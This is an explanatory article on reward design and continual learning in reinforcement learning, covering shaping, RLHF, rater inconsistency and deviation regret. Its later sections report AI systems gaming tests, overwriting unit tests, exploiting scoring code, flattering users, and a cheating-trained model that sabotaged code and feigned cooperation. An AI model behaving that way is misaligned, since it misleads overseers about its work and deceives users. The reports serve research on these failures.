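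Still, rewarding correct answers can improve a model in ways that random rewards can't. Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model's arithmetic. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement, and they raised the model's performance above the estimated ceiling it had before training.

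## Rewards taken from human judgement and automatic tests

Answers to arithmetic problems are easy to reward correctly because the problems have right answers. Developers also train systems on tasks with no answer key, such as making deliveries quietly or replying tactfully. For these tasks, they write a reward by hand, infer one from people's behaviour or stated preferences, or run an automatic test.

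### Rewarding progress

When a reward for success alone would come too rarely, designers add smaller rewards for signs of progress, a practice known as reward shaping. This can backfire, as with the runner who could collect reward by slowing down and speeding up again. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a numerical example with a bicycle on a row of four positions that leads to a goal. Each move along the row has a reward of −1, and the move onto the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move toward the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 from each round trip. Without a discount, it collects more reward by riding back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had run into the same problem in 1998. Their simulated cyclist got a reward for riding toward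 the goal and no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a rough score for how promising it is. For each move from s to s′, the agent receives an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the potentials along the row are 0, 3, 6 and 9 and there is no discount, a step forward adds 3 and a step back subtracts 3. A round trip then reduces the total reward by 2, as it did before the shaping.

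This works because most of the extra rewards cancel when added up over a run. With discounting, the γΦ(s′) from one step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks toward zero as the run continues. Every policy therefore loses the same amount, Φ(first state), and the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward changes the best policy in at least some environments.

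The ideal potential is the true value of each state. A designer who knew those values wouldn't need to train the agent, but rough guesses also help. In a grid world where moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as the potential, and their agent learned faster. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential built into its value estimates. Potential-based shaping therefore gives the agent a hint about the world without adding a preference. Keramati and Gutkin's reward for reducing thirst has a very similar form, but it doesn't multiply the later drive by γ. If it did, the total reward would be the same whatever the animal did, so the animal would have no reason to drink.

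According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful work in robotics has used simpler shaping rewards without this guarantee. A well-known failure comes from the boat-racing video game *CoastRunners*, where players score points by hitting targets along the course. In 2016, an agent at OpenAI found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. It circled there, crashing into things, and never finished the race. *Reward Function Design* uses this example to illustrate reward hacking.

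### Working backwards from behaviour

A designer who can't write down the reward can try to infer it from someone's behaviour. Stuart Russell proposed this method, inverse reinforcement learning, in 1998. Suppose the office manager steers the delivery robot herself for a week and sends it to the dock whenever its battery is low. Many reward functions fit her behaviour. The robot's original one does, and so does the same function with every number doubled, with potential-based shaping added, or with a penalty of 300 instead of 3 for a rescue. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, because it makes every policy equally good. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the shaping theorem by characterising every change to a reward that leaves the best policies the same.

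The choice among these rewards matters as soon as something changes. Suppose a new short cut strands the robot once in 100 trips. If the penalty for a rescue is 3, the expected loss is about 0.03 per trip. If the penalty is 300, the expected loss is 3 per trip, which is more than a parcel is worth.

When a person often picks the worse of two options, her mistakes suggest that the options differ little in utility. The usual model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that she chooses option c with probability proportional to e^(βU(c)), where U is the option's utility and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. With β at 1, she picks an option worth 1 more than the alternative 73% of the time, and one worth 3 more 95% of the time.

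But only the product βU affects her choices, so a careful person with weak preferences behaves just like a careless person with strong ones. So does a person with exactly opposite preferences and a β of −1, which means she tends to choose what she likes less. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that looking for the simplest explanation doesn't rule out this last person. They suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which gives more weight to decisions they have thought about for longer.

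Stuart Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a machine should remain uncertain about what people want and keep learning from their behaviour. Suppose a robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 2 to its manager and a 40% chance of being worth −2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.4, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot lets her decide, and she knows what she wants, the expected value is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the robot has a reason to let her switch it off. This reason depends on her judgement. If she decides wrongly 40% of the time, letting her decide has an expected value of 0.4, the same as acting at once.

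### From comparisons to scores

Asking people which behaviour they prefer is a more direct way to learn a reward than watching them act. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used about 900 human choices between pairs of short video clips to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, without writing a reward for it. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) all the leading AI laboratories now use it.

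For a language model, the reward model's scores predict raters' choices between two answers through the Bradley-Terry formula,

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

which is Boltzmann rationality for two options with β set to 1. A reward gap of 0 predicts an even split, and a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of choices go to A. Adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, because the formula contains only the gap.

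Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to increase

r − λ × ln(new probability of the answer / old probability).

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the original model, and λ sets its strength.

If raters split 60 to 40 in favour of A, the best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. The same gap would fit a hundred people who all find A slightly better, or an office where 60 people strongly prefer short answers and 40 strongly dislike them. The formula treats both cases as a weak shared preference, and the reinforcement learning step can turn it into a strong one. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/λ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the two answers started out equally likely and λ is 1, the model gives A 60% of the time, matching the raters. If λ is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58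 to 1, and the model gives A 98% of the time.

With three answers, the scores can go against the majority. Suppose three raters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. A majority prefers A to B and A to C, but A wins only 6 of its 10 comparisons, while B wins 7 because everyone prefers B to C. If raters compare each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry scores put B first. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the method can act like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival.

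Human raters often disagree about which of two answers is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgements behind two public datasets and found that raters disagreed on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other, after leaving out cases where nobody felt strongly. Most disagreements came from unclear requests or differences in taste, such as how long an answer should be. One large reward model gave its preferred answer an average probability of 84% when the raters agreed, but the average was still 76% when most of them had called the pair a tie. Zhang and colleagues identified divisive answers better with a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores instead of a single number.

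Raters may also judge something other than what the developers intend. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes someone who prefers the faster of two paths because she assumes the trained agent will follow it perfectly. If the agent makes mistakes, labelling the slower path as better might have produced a safer policy.

### Whether raters have a preference to measure

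Reward modelling also assumes that each rater has a settled preference, which psychologists have long doubted. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked students to choose between two bets and later to put a price on each one. Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed a student about these two:

| | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose | His prices |
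|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11/36 | 1,600 points | 150 points | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 35/36 | 400 points | 100 points | 400, 400, 400 |

Each bet is worth about 385 points on average. He chose B over A all three times, though he had priced A higher every time. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward, whereas a choice has no such starting point. Their paper *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same reversals in a Las Vegas casino. This matters for reward models because some datasets record choices and others record ratings. In one of the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, raters chose the answer they preferred, and in the other they scored each answer from 1 to 5.

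Wording can also change people's choices, for example when a 90% survival rate is described as a 10% mortality rate. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for similar inconsistencies in two datasets of ratings. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave a dangerous request about a nuclear reactor the highest possible harm score, but gave a reworded version 0.

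In the harm dataset, the same person's scores for similar prompts differed by at least 15 points in 36% of cases. That figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and it overstates the problem because in four of them one prompt really was more harmful. For the three pairs with the same meaning, 29% of the scores still differed by more than 15 points.

More consistent raters also judged prompts to be about 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so more ratings of the same kind wouldn't average out the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't shown that removing these raters produces a better reward model. Lambert writes in *The Nature of Preferences* that people's preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row, while the reward model treats every label as independent.

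Wu (*Aligning to Illusions*, 2026) asked 50 people to choose between two AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. One participant praised the accuracy of a rejected answer that called Lucifer a planet. The experiment suggests that people's stated reasons are poor evidence of why they chose something. It is weaker evidence about the choices themselves, since someone might compare two answers carefully and then only skim the next page.

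### Whether preferences are the right target

Even if a person's preferences are stable, they might be the wrong thing to aim for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, which a ranking leaves out. Someone who orders soup for her health may want the salad tomorrow, while someone who orders it to save money may want the cheap burger, yet both could rank today's dishes the same way. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute.

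Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that preferences change over a lifetime and can conflict from one situation to the next. They think an AI assistant should follow standards for a good assistant, much as doctors have standards to follow, and that the people affected would negotiate those standards. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a minimum set of properties that a system must never violate, even if many people would prefer it to.

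*Constructive Alignment* (2026) also objects that measuring how well a system satisfies preferences can't show whether it gave people what they wanted or changed what they wanted. Russell's example is social media algorithms, which he says learn to make users' clicks more predictable.

There is also a good case for keeping preferences. Many tasks involve a clear difference in quality, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences about those. They also accept that training on a weak preference, such as choosing A in 75% of contexts, can be reasonable. Negotiated standards would have to come from people too, and their views on a rule could depend on its wording as much as their ratings do.

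Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not object to a single reward for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against comfort. So the disagreement is mostly about systems that advise someone on everything for years. Russell's approach treats that person's preferences as unknown, but he lists changing preferences and conflicts between people among its open problems.

### Answer keys, written principles and reward code

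For some tasks, developers can replace the rater with a verifiable reward, based on something like an answer key or a unit test. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training R1-Zero this way, with an extra reward for using the right format. Its score on the AIME 2024 maths contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models because it had found they could lead to reward hacking in large-scale training. However, a unit test can show that a function returns the right number, but not that another programmer could understand the code.

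Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, uses written principles to replace many human judgements about harm. A model answers a prompt, checks its answer against a principle, criticises it and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. Developers train a reward model on these choices, as they do with human choices in RLHF. Anyone can read and criticise the principles, which is harder to do with thousands of separate ratings. But the model still has to interpret them, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues noted in 2024 that even strong models had trouble reproducing human judgements on subtle moral questions.

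Language models can also write reward functions. In 2023 Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues built Eureka, which gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and Eureka trained a simulated robot with each one. Eureka kept the best and gave GPT-4 statistics on how the value of each of its parts changed during training, so that GPT-4 could write better versions. After five rounds, GPT-4's reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. One of these reward functions helped train a simulated hand to spin a pen.

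This is close to the search that Singh and colleagues ran for their thirsty agent, but it replaced fitness with a task score that people still had to write.

| Source of the reward | Tasks it suits | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | Games and robot control | A measure of success, and often shaping |
| Observed behaviour | Skills that people can demonstrate, such as driving | Demonstrations and a theory of their mistakes |
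| Human comparisons | Tone, style and general helpfulness | Thousands of judgements |
| AI judgements | Large numbers of similar cases, such as harmful requests | Written principles |
| Automatic test | Maths and programming | Answer keys and tests |
| Reward code from a language model | Robot skills in a fast simulator | A task score |

### Too much of a good score

A reward model may predict people's choices well on ordinary answers and fail on the unusual ones that training finds. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2023. Human judgements are expensive, so they let one large reward model stand in for people's true preferences and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then had a small model pick the best of n answers and used the large one to check how good the pick really was. The true score followed the curve

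d(α − βd),

where d is a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score rises until d reaches α/(2β) and then falls. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, for example, it peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is back to zero when d is 5, while the small model's own score keeps rising. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem.

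Wu ran a similar test with reward models trained on partly wrong labels. When half the labels were wrong, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random, as judged by a reward model trained on the original labels. But the faulty model's own scores rose with every increase in the number of answers. Developers could easily miss smaller faults, since accuracy on pairs of answers fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong.

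Automatic tests are also open to reward hacking. For instance, a model can replace a unit test with code that always reports success. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model exploited the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% of attempts at a larger set of mainly software tasks. METR thought one likely reason was that the model could read the scoring code in the research tasks.

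In October 2025 Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini published ImpossibleBench, which uses programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. A model can pass only by ignoring the instructions, so the pass rate measures how often it cheats. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version. Stricter instructions and hidden tests reduced the cheating, which suggests that such figures depend heavily on the setup.

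Some of these failures have appeared in publicly released models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In February 2025 Anthropic had disclosed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that worked only for the specific cases being tested.

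Penalising lies doesn't necessarily stop an agent from lying. *Reward Function Design* argues that if a reward depends only on visible behaviour, the penalty applies only to lies that somebody detects. A capable agent could therefore learn to lie where nobody checks.

### Preferences in the trained models

Training might also give a model consistent preferences of its own. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested for such preferences by asking language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving money or saving lives. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome. Larger models had more consistent preferences and violated transitivity less often. Their utilities for lotteries were also closer to the expected utility of the prizes. Some of the preferences were disturbing; GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that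 a life in some countries was worth several times as much as a life in others.

The method forces a model to choose even when it has no preference. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) quotes Khan and colleagues' warning that "narrow experiments and a selective assessment of evidence" can give an incomplete picture of a model's cultural values. When Khan and colleagues let GPT-4o answer that lives in different countries were equally valuable, it mostly did. The exchange rates may therefore reflect small biases in how the model breaks ties, which the fitted utilities turn into large differences in value.

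Wu's tests of fifteen language models suggest that their choices can also be easy to overturn. Each model chose between two answers and explained why. When Wu calmly told the models they had chosen the other answer, nine of them almost never accepted this. But under explicit pressure to change their minds, the typical model gave up its original choice 91% of the time. These choices were about chatbot answers, so a model might hold a preference about human lives more firmly. Still, consistent answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of a preference that guides what a model does.

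In November 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model on programming tasks where it knew ways to cheat. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage code and pretend to be cooperative in other tests. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model cheated just as much, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The tasks and rewards were the same in both cases, so a model's reward function isn't enough to predict the tendencies it will acquire.

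## The theory of learning that never ends

Developers usually freeze a system's weights after training. Theorists of continual learning have tried to work out when that is a mistake, and the answer depends largely on how much of its world an agent can represent. They have mostly produced definitions and arguments, with a few proofs and small simulations.

### Agents that never settle

The formal definition of a continual problem, as one whose best agents never stop learning, comes from Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted it to work for any agent, whatever is inside it, so they treat an agent as a rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history. The designer then picks a set of base behaviours. For a neural network, each setting of the weights could be one base behaviour. A learning rule chooses a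 base behaviour after every history, as training does when it adjusts the weights. The agent settles if it acts like a single base behaviour from some point on. In symbols, there must be a history h that can actually occur and a base behaviour b for which

λ(hh′) = b(hh′)

for every continuation h′ that can occur, where λ is the agent. A continual learner never settles, and a problem is continual if all the best agents available to the designer are continual learners.

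Whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on the choice of base behaviours. Suppose the delivery robot delivers when its battery is high and docks when it is low. If the base behaviours are "always deliver" and "always dock", the robot switches between them forever and counts as a continual learner. If they include "deliver when high, dock when low", the same robot in the same office settled on that behaviour on its first day and does not count. Abel and colleagues prove that we can describe any agent as switching among base behaviours, in infinitely many ways, and that a different choice of base behaviours can turn almost any continual problem into an ordinary one. They argue that any definition of learning needs some reference point, and that in practice the designer's network and computing budget largely determine that point.

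The switching test also counts some agents that learn nothing as continual learners. A robot that delivers on odd days and docks on even days, whatever happens, passes because it never stops switching. The definition of a continual problem avoids this difficulty by considering only the best agents, which keep switching because they would get less reward if they stopped.

In a simple simulation by Abel and colleagues, an agent moved around a grid that had ten versions, with different walls and rewards. The version had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing at each step, and the agent couldn't see which one it was in. One agent always moved its value estimates a tenth of the way toward each new result, while another gradually reduced that fraction to zero. Over 250 runs, the first agent earned more on average, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising.

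### A small agent in a big world

In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton gave a reason to expect such problems to be common. Their big world hypothesis, as quoted in a University of Edinburgh lecture, is that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Such an agent can't store the value of every situation, so it must use approximations that suit its present circumstances and revise them later. Bowling and Elelimy explain that the world can then look unpredictable and changeable to the agent even if the rules behind it never change.

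Suppose an agent has to predict a number that keeps alternating between 0 for 100 steps and 1 for 100 steps. The agent can store little more than its current estimate. If it averages everything it has seen, it moves its estimate 1/n of the way toward the nth observation. The estimate changes less and less and ends up near 0.5, with a squared error of about 0.25 at every step.

If the agent instead moves its estimate a tenth of the way each time, the error after a flip starts at 1 and then shrinks to 0.9, 0.81 and so on. The squared errors add up to 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3, which is an average of about 0.05 over the 100 steps. Copying the latest observation would do even better, but only if the observations are accurate. The table also shows what happens if each observation contains random noise with a variance of 1:

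| Method | Average squared error | With noisy observations |
|---|---|---|
| Average everything | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Move a tenth of the way | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Copy the latest observation | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| Know the schedule | 0 | 0 |

With the noise, a tenth is close to the best fixed fraction. With a larger fraction, the agent responds to flips sooner but follows the noise, and with a smaller one, it smooths out the noise but responds too slowly. This tradeoff is a small version of the stability–plasticity dilemma, the conflict between keeping what an agent has learned and adapting to what is new.

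An agent that could count to 100 and remember both values would have nothing left to learn. For that agent, the world is an ordinary Markov process with 200 states, one for each step of the cycle. The smaller agent has to keep learning because it can't represent the cycle. Similarly, according to McGill University (2026) course slides, an agent that sees which decision process it is in faces ordinary reinforcement learning, while one that sees only the state has to keep adapting.

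Behdin and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Sutton and others that tracking can beat convergence in a stationary world when the agent's observations leave out relevant information. In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about agents whose limited computation restricts how much information they can use. In most theories of learning, the gap between an agent's performance and the best possible performance shrinks to zero as the agent gathers information, but in continual learning it typically persists.

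The agent that averages everything also reveals a loophole in the 2023 definition. Its estimate keeps changing by tiny amounts, so it never settles exactly, even though it has practically stopped learning. Under a looser version that Abel and colleagues mention, an agent settles by coming close enough to a base behaviour, so this agent would count as having settled.

### Four foundations and their replacements

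Bowling and Elelimy argue that continual learning conflicts with four standard assumptions of reinforcement learning:

| Usual foundation | Their objection | Their replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The environment is a Markov decision process | Researchers usually also assume that the agent can return to earlier states | A history process |
| Learning produces a finished policy or value function | A small agent's best policy keeps changing | Behaviour in response to experience |
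| The score is the expected sum of rewards | Estimating it requires restarting the world many times | Deviation regret |
| Benchmarks consist of repeatable episodes | They test agents where continual learning is unnecessary | Worlds with no resets and no clear Markov state |

These habits support one another. Researchers who want an optimal policy need a mathematical model in which one exists, and they test their methods on games that have an optimal policy. Bowling and Elelimy at first proposed replacements for all four foundations, but their later paper formally replaces only the Markov decision process and the expected sum of rewards. For benchmarks, they suggest using a modest world and limiting the agent's capacity so that the world is still too big for the agent.

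A history process specifies the probability of each observation given the whole history so far and the agent's latest action. It need not repeat itself, and the agent may never get a second chance at anything. This makes the usual scores hard to use. If one robot ends up in a busy office and another in a quiet one, and neither can leave, the first may have a higher average reward just because it was lucky in where it ended up.

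### Deviation regret

Bowling and Elelimy propose judging an agent in the situations it actually reaches. A deviation is a systematic change to the agent's policy, such as "turn left wherever you would have turned right" or "use this fixed policy instead". At each step, one compares the reward the agent could expect over the next H steps with the deviation and without it. The average difference is the deviation regret:

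ρ = (1/T) × the sum over t = 1, …, T of (E[G_t | φ(σ), h_{t−1}] − E[G_t | σ, h_{t−1}]).

Here σ is the agent's learning rule, φ(σ) is the same rule with the deviation applied to every policy it picks, and h_{t−1} is the agent's actual history. G_t is the discounted reward over the H steps starting at t, R_t + γR_{t+1} + … + γ^{H−1}R_{t+H−1}. An agent is hindsight rational for a set of deviations if its regret for each of them approaches zero as T grows. The idea comes from the theory of repeated games.

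Bowling and Elelimy give an example with two states, pictured here as two floors. A robot earns 2 per step upstairs and 1 per step downstairs, and changing floors costs 10. With a discount of 0.5, staying upstairs forever is worth 4. Suppose the robot has gone downstairs to explore. Staying there is now worth 2, while going back is worth −10 + 0.5 × 4 = −8, so staying incurs a regret of zero. Policy regret, an older measure, would still compare the robot with one that had never gone down and earned 4. But if the discount is 0.95, staying downstairs is worth 20 and going back is worth −10 + 0.95 × 40 = 28, so staying incurs a regret of 8.

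The result also depends on the allowed deviations. Suppose the reward in the flipping-number task is minus the squared error. If the only deviations are constant predictions, the agent that averages everything has no regret in the long run, because 0.5 is the best constant. If "copy the latest observation" is also allowed, the agent's regret with accurate observations and a horizon of one step is 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. An agent can therefore be hindsight rational just because the deviations it is compared with are poor.

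Bowling and Elelimy tested the measure on a simulated swimmer that never starts over. They trained ten agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 50 million steps. All ten improved at first but had stopped learning by about 20 million steps. Bowling and Elelimy then used saved copies of each agent's network as deviations. Once an agent had failed, the best of its saved copies would almost always have earned more. The network could therefore represent a better policy than the one it was using, which a falling average reward alone would not have shown.

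### Objections to deviation regret

An agent with one life can't go back and try the deviation, but Bowling and Elelimy say it can estimate the result by reweighting the rewards it received. If the agent had a 50% chance of turning left and the deviation would have made it 90%, rewards after a left turn count 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as much. They prove that this estimate approaches the true regret as experience grows, as long as the agent always gives every action at least some minimum probability c.

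The guarantee may have little practical use over long horizons because the weights multiply at each step. The proof allows a weight of up to 1/c^H, which is ten billion if c is 0.1 and H is 10. A few lucky sequences could then dominate the estimate for a very long time.

Bowling and Elelimy also accept the possible objection that a different policy would have led the agent into different situations. They say their measure shows how much the agent would have preferred the deviation in the situations it did reach. For the same reason, deviation regret does not rank agents. In their example, an agent's first move is an uninformed choice between left and right. Left leads to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, and right leads to endless games of Go against a strong player. An agent that goes left will earn more than an excellent learner that goes right,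 but their regrets come from different games, so comparing them is not very informative. Bowling and Elelimy concede that leaderboards may still need expected reward.

Another worry is that an agent could avoid regret by going where there is nothing to learn. Bowling and Elelimy suggest slowly lengthening the horizon, so that the agent eventually regrets staying. This works only if the agent can leave. If a robot falls down the stairs and breaks at step 100, no policy helps afterwards, so its later regret is zero, and the regret from the first 100 steps shrinks toward zero as T grows. Bowling and Elelimy would say that the robot is doing as well as it can in the world it has reached, but an office manager would want a score that counted the fall.

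### A goal that stays fixed

Bowling and Elelimy drop the Markov assumption for the environment but keep it for the goal. They assume that the agent's preference over histories satisfies all the axioms for a Markov reward, including temporal γ-indifference. Abel and colleagues also start from a given reward function. Neither account explains where the reward comes from or how an agent should revise it.

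This matters when people change their minds. If the office manager starts to care more about quiet than speed, a fixed Markov reward can reflect this change only if the observation includes her current priorities, just as it had to include the coffee drinker's cup count. Someone still has to find out what those priorities are and how to weigh them.

### The case for learning after release

Behdin and colleagues want systems to keep learning after release wherever a trustworthy reward is still available. They list four sources of change. An agent's own actions can alter its world, as when a recommendation system changes what its users like. The world also changes by itself, people revise their goals, and situations come up that training didn't cover.

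One of their examples is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began matching drivers to passengers with a system that kept learning from completed rides. Each match moves a driver across the city and so changes which matches are possible next. Behdin and colleagues report that the system added more than $30 million a year in revenue. Cursor Tab, which was updated every 1.5 to 2 hours, made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These results support frequent updates, but Cursor's releases could equally be called very frequent retraining.

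In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten desirable properties of an agent that never stops learning. They know of no published test in which one agent had them all. The agent should learn throughout a single life, without resets or signals that a new task has begun. It should remember useful things and stay able to learn, within fixed limits on memory and computation. The list also includes choosing what to sense, crediting actions whose effects come much later, and learning skills before any reward makes them useful.

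Studying these properties separately can make an agent look better than it is. For example, an agent can avoid forgetting by no longer updating, but then it stops learning. It can also store and replay all its experience, or use a separate network for every task, but both methods need ever more storage or computation. Meinert and colleagues call their list of ten properties opinionated, and they don't claim that a continual learner must have all of them.

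### Risk in a single life

Expected reward is an average over all the lives an agent might have, but a deployed agent has only one. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, ask how such an agent could be cautious. A risk measure assigns a number to an uncertain outcome, such as the average of its worst 5% of cases. Rojas and Lee require that the agent can calculate its risk from a finite memory and that new observations never stop influencing its assessments and behaviour.

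Rojas and Lee argue that the two usual kinds of risk measure can't meet both requirements. A static measure evaluates the result at a fixed time N, so observations after N have no influence. If N is infinite, the agent would need unlimited memory. A nested measure calculates today's risk from tomorrow's, tomorrow's from the next day's, and so on. This requires assessments to be consistent over time, which they take to mean that an agent can't change its mind about which of two prospects is riskier.

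The argument about nested measures is less convincing, because consistency usually demands less than that. Suppose a manager thinks today that sending a parcel by train is safer than by van, then reverses her view tomorrow when she hears of a rail strike. She is still consistent, but she would not be if she preferred the van today while knowing that she would prefer the train tomorrow whatever the news. Rojas and Lee propose a new class, ergodic risk measures, which they say meets both requirements.

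### Retraining and larger models

Many developers would say they already deal with change by retraining, and by the 2023 definition, a system that they retrain forever may never settle either. Behdin and colleagues accept that retraining at intervals is a legitimate learning rule, but they object that people usually decide when and how to retrain, whereas an agent could learn to decide this from its own experience.

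The flipping-number task suggests that the interval between updates matters more than who chooses it. A frozen predictor that copies the latest accurate observation every ten steps is wrong for one to ten steps after each flip. Its average squared error is therefore between 0.01 and 0.10, similar to that of the agent that keeps learning. If it instead updates every 100 steps, halfway between flips, it is wrong half the time. Its average squared error is then 0.5, twice the 0.25 of an agent that always predicts 0.5.

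A larger model might also avoid the need to learn, as the agent that knew the schedule did. Behdin and colleagues reply that broad training gives an agent a good start but can't cover everything it will meet. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton and Javed extend the big world hypothesis to simulators, which they also consider far too simple to stand in for the world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* argues that an agent is part of its world and therefore limited by it, whatever its capacity.

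But an agent doesn't need to represent everything. A delivery robot, for example, can ignore whatever doesn't affect its parcels. A fixed model is good enough if what it leaves out, however much that is, has little effect on the agent's reward. A model with frozen weights can also adapt by using recent observations as part of its input. Behdin and colleagues regard this as a possible form of continual learning, but doubt that a limited amount of input is enough for exploring and for learning from delayed rewards.

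Safety may be a better reason to keep a policy fixed, since developers can test it thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues answer that a fixed policy becomes unsafe as the world changes around it. This is a good argument against leaving a policy unchanged for years, but a self-updating policy is still hard to check. Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they tested theirs by repeatedly switching between policies in live use.

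### What needs an experiment

Definitions can establish what makes a problem continual. If a practical fixed policy does as well as any learner, the problem isn't continual, and a designer who claims otherwise has to say which base behaviours she has in mind. But Abel and colleagues prove that no program can determine, for every agent, environment and set of base behaviours, whether the agent settles. For a particular robot, someone has to measure how fast its world changes and how much reward it gains by learning.

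Such measurements are easy to get wrong. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) summarises a talk in which Javed showed that methods that work well for networks with spare capacity can fail when the world is too big for the agent. A test that gives the agent a large network and a small game could therefore favour the wrong method.

Another problem, according to *Position: Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2025), is that researchers often choose an algorithm's settings by running it for 200 million frames of an Atari game, then report its results over the same length of time. An agent with only one life can't try out settings over that whole life beforehand. All the algorithms did equally well when Mesbahi and colleagues tuned them over the agent's whole life, but those designed for continual learning beat the standard ones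 when tuning was limited to a fraction of it.

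## Why networks forget or stop learning: controlled experiments

A network that keeps learning can go wrong in two ways. In catastrophic forgetting, training on something new makes the network lose abilities it already had. In loss of plasticity, the network gets worse at learning anything new, whether or not it remembers what it learned before. Fixing one problem may not help with the other, so researchers usually study them in separate experiments.

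### How new learning overwrites old

Suppose the delivery robot uses a tiny network to predict how many minutes a trip will take. The network has one weight for using the lift and one for taking a short cut, and its prediction is the sum of the weights that apply. Both weights start at 0. In the first month, every trip uses both the lift and the short cut and takes 2 minutes. Because the two always occur together, training raises both weights equally, to 1 each.

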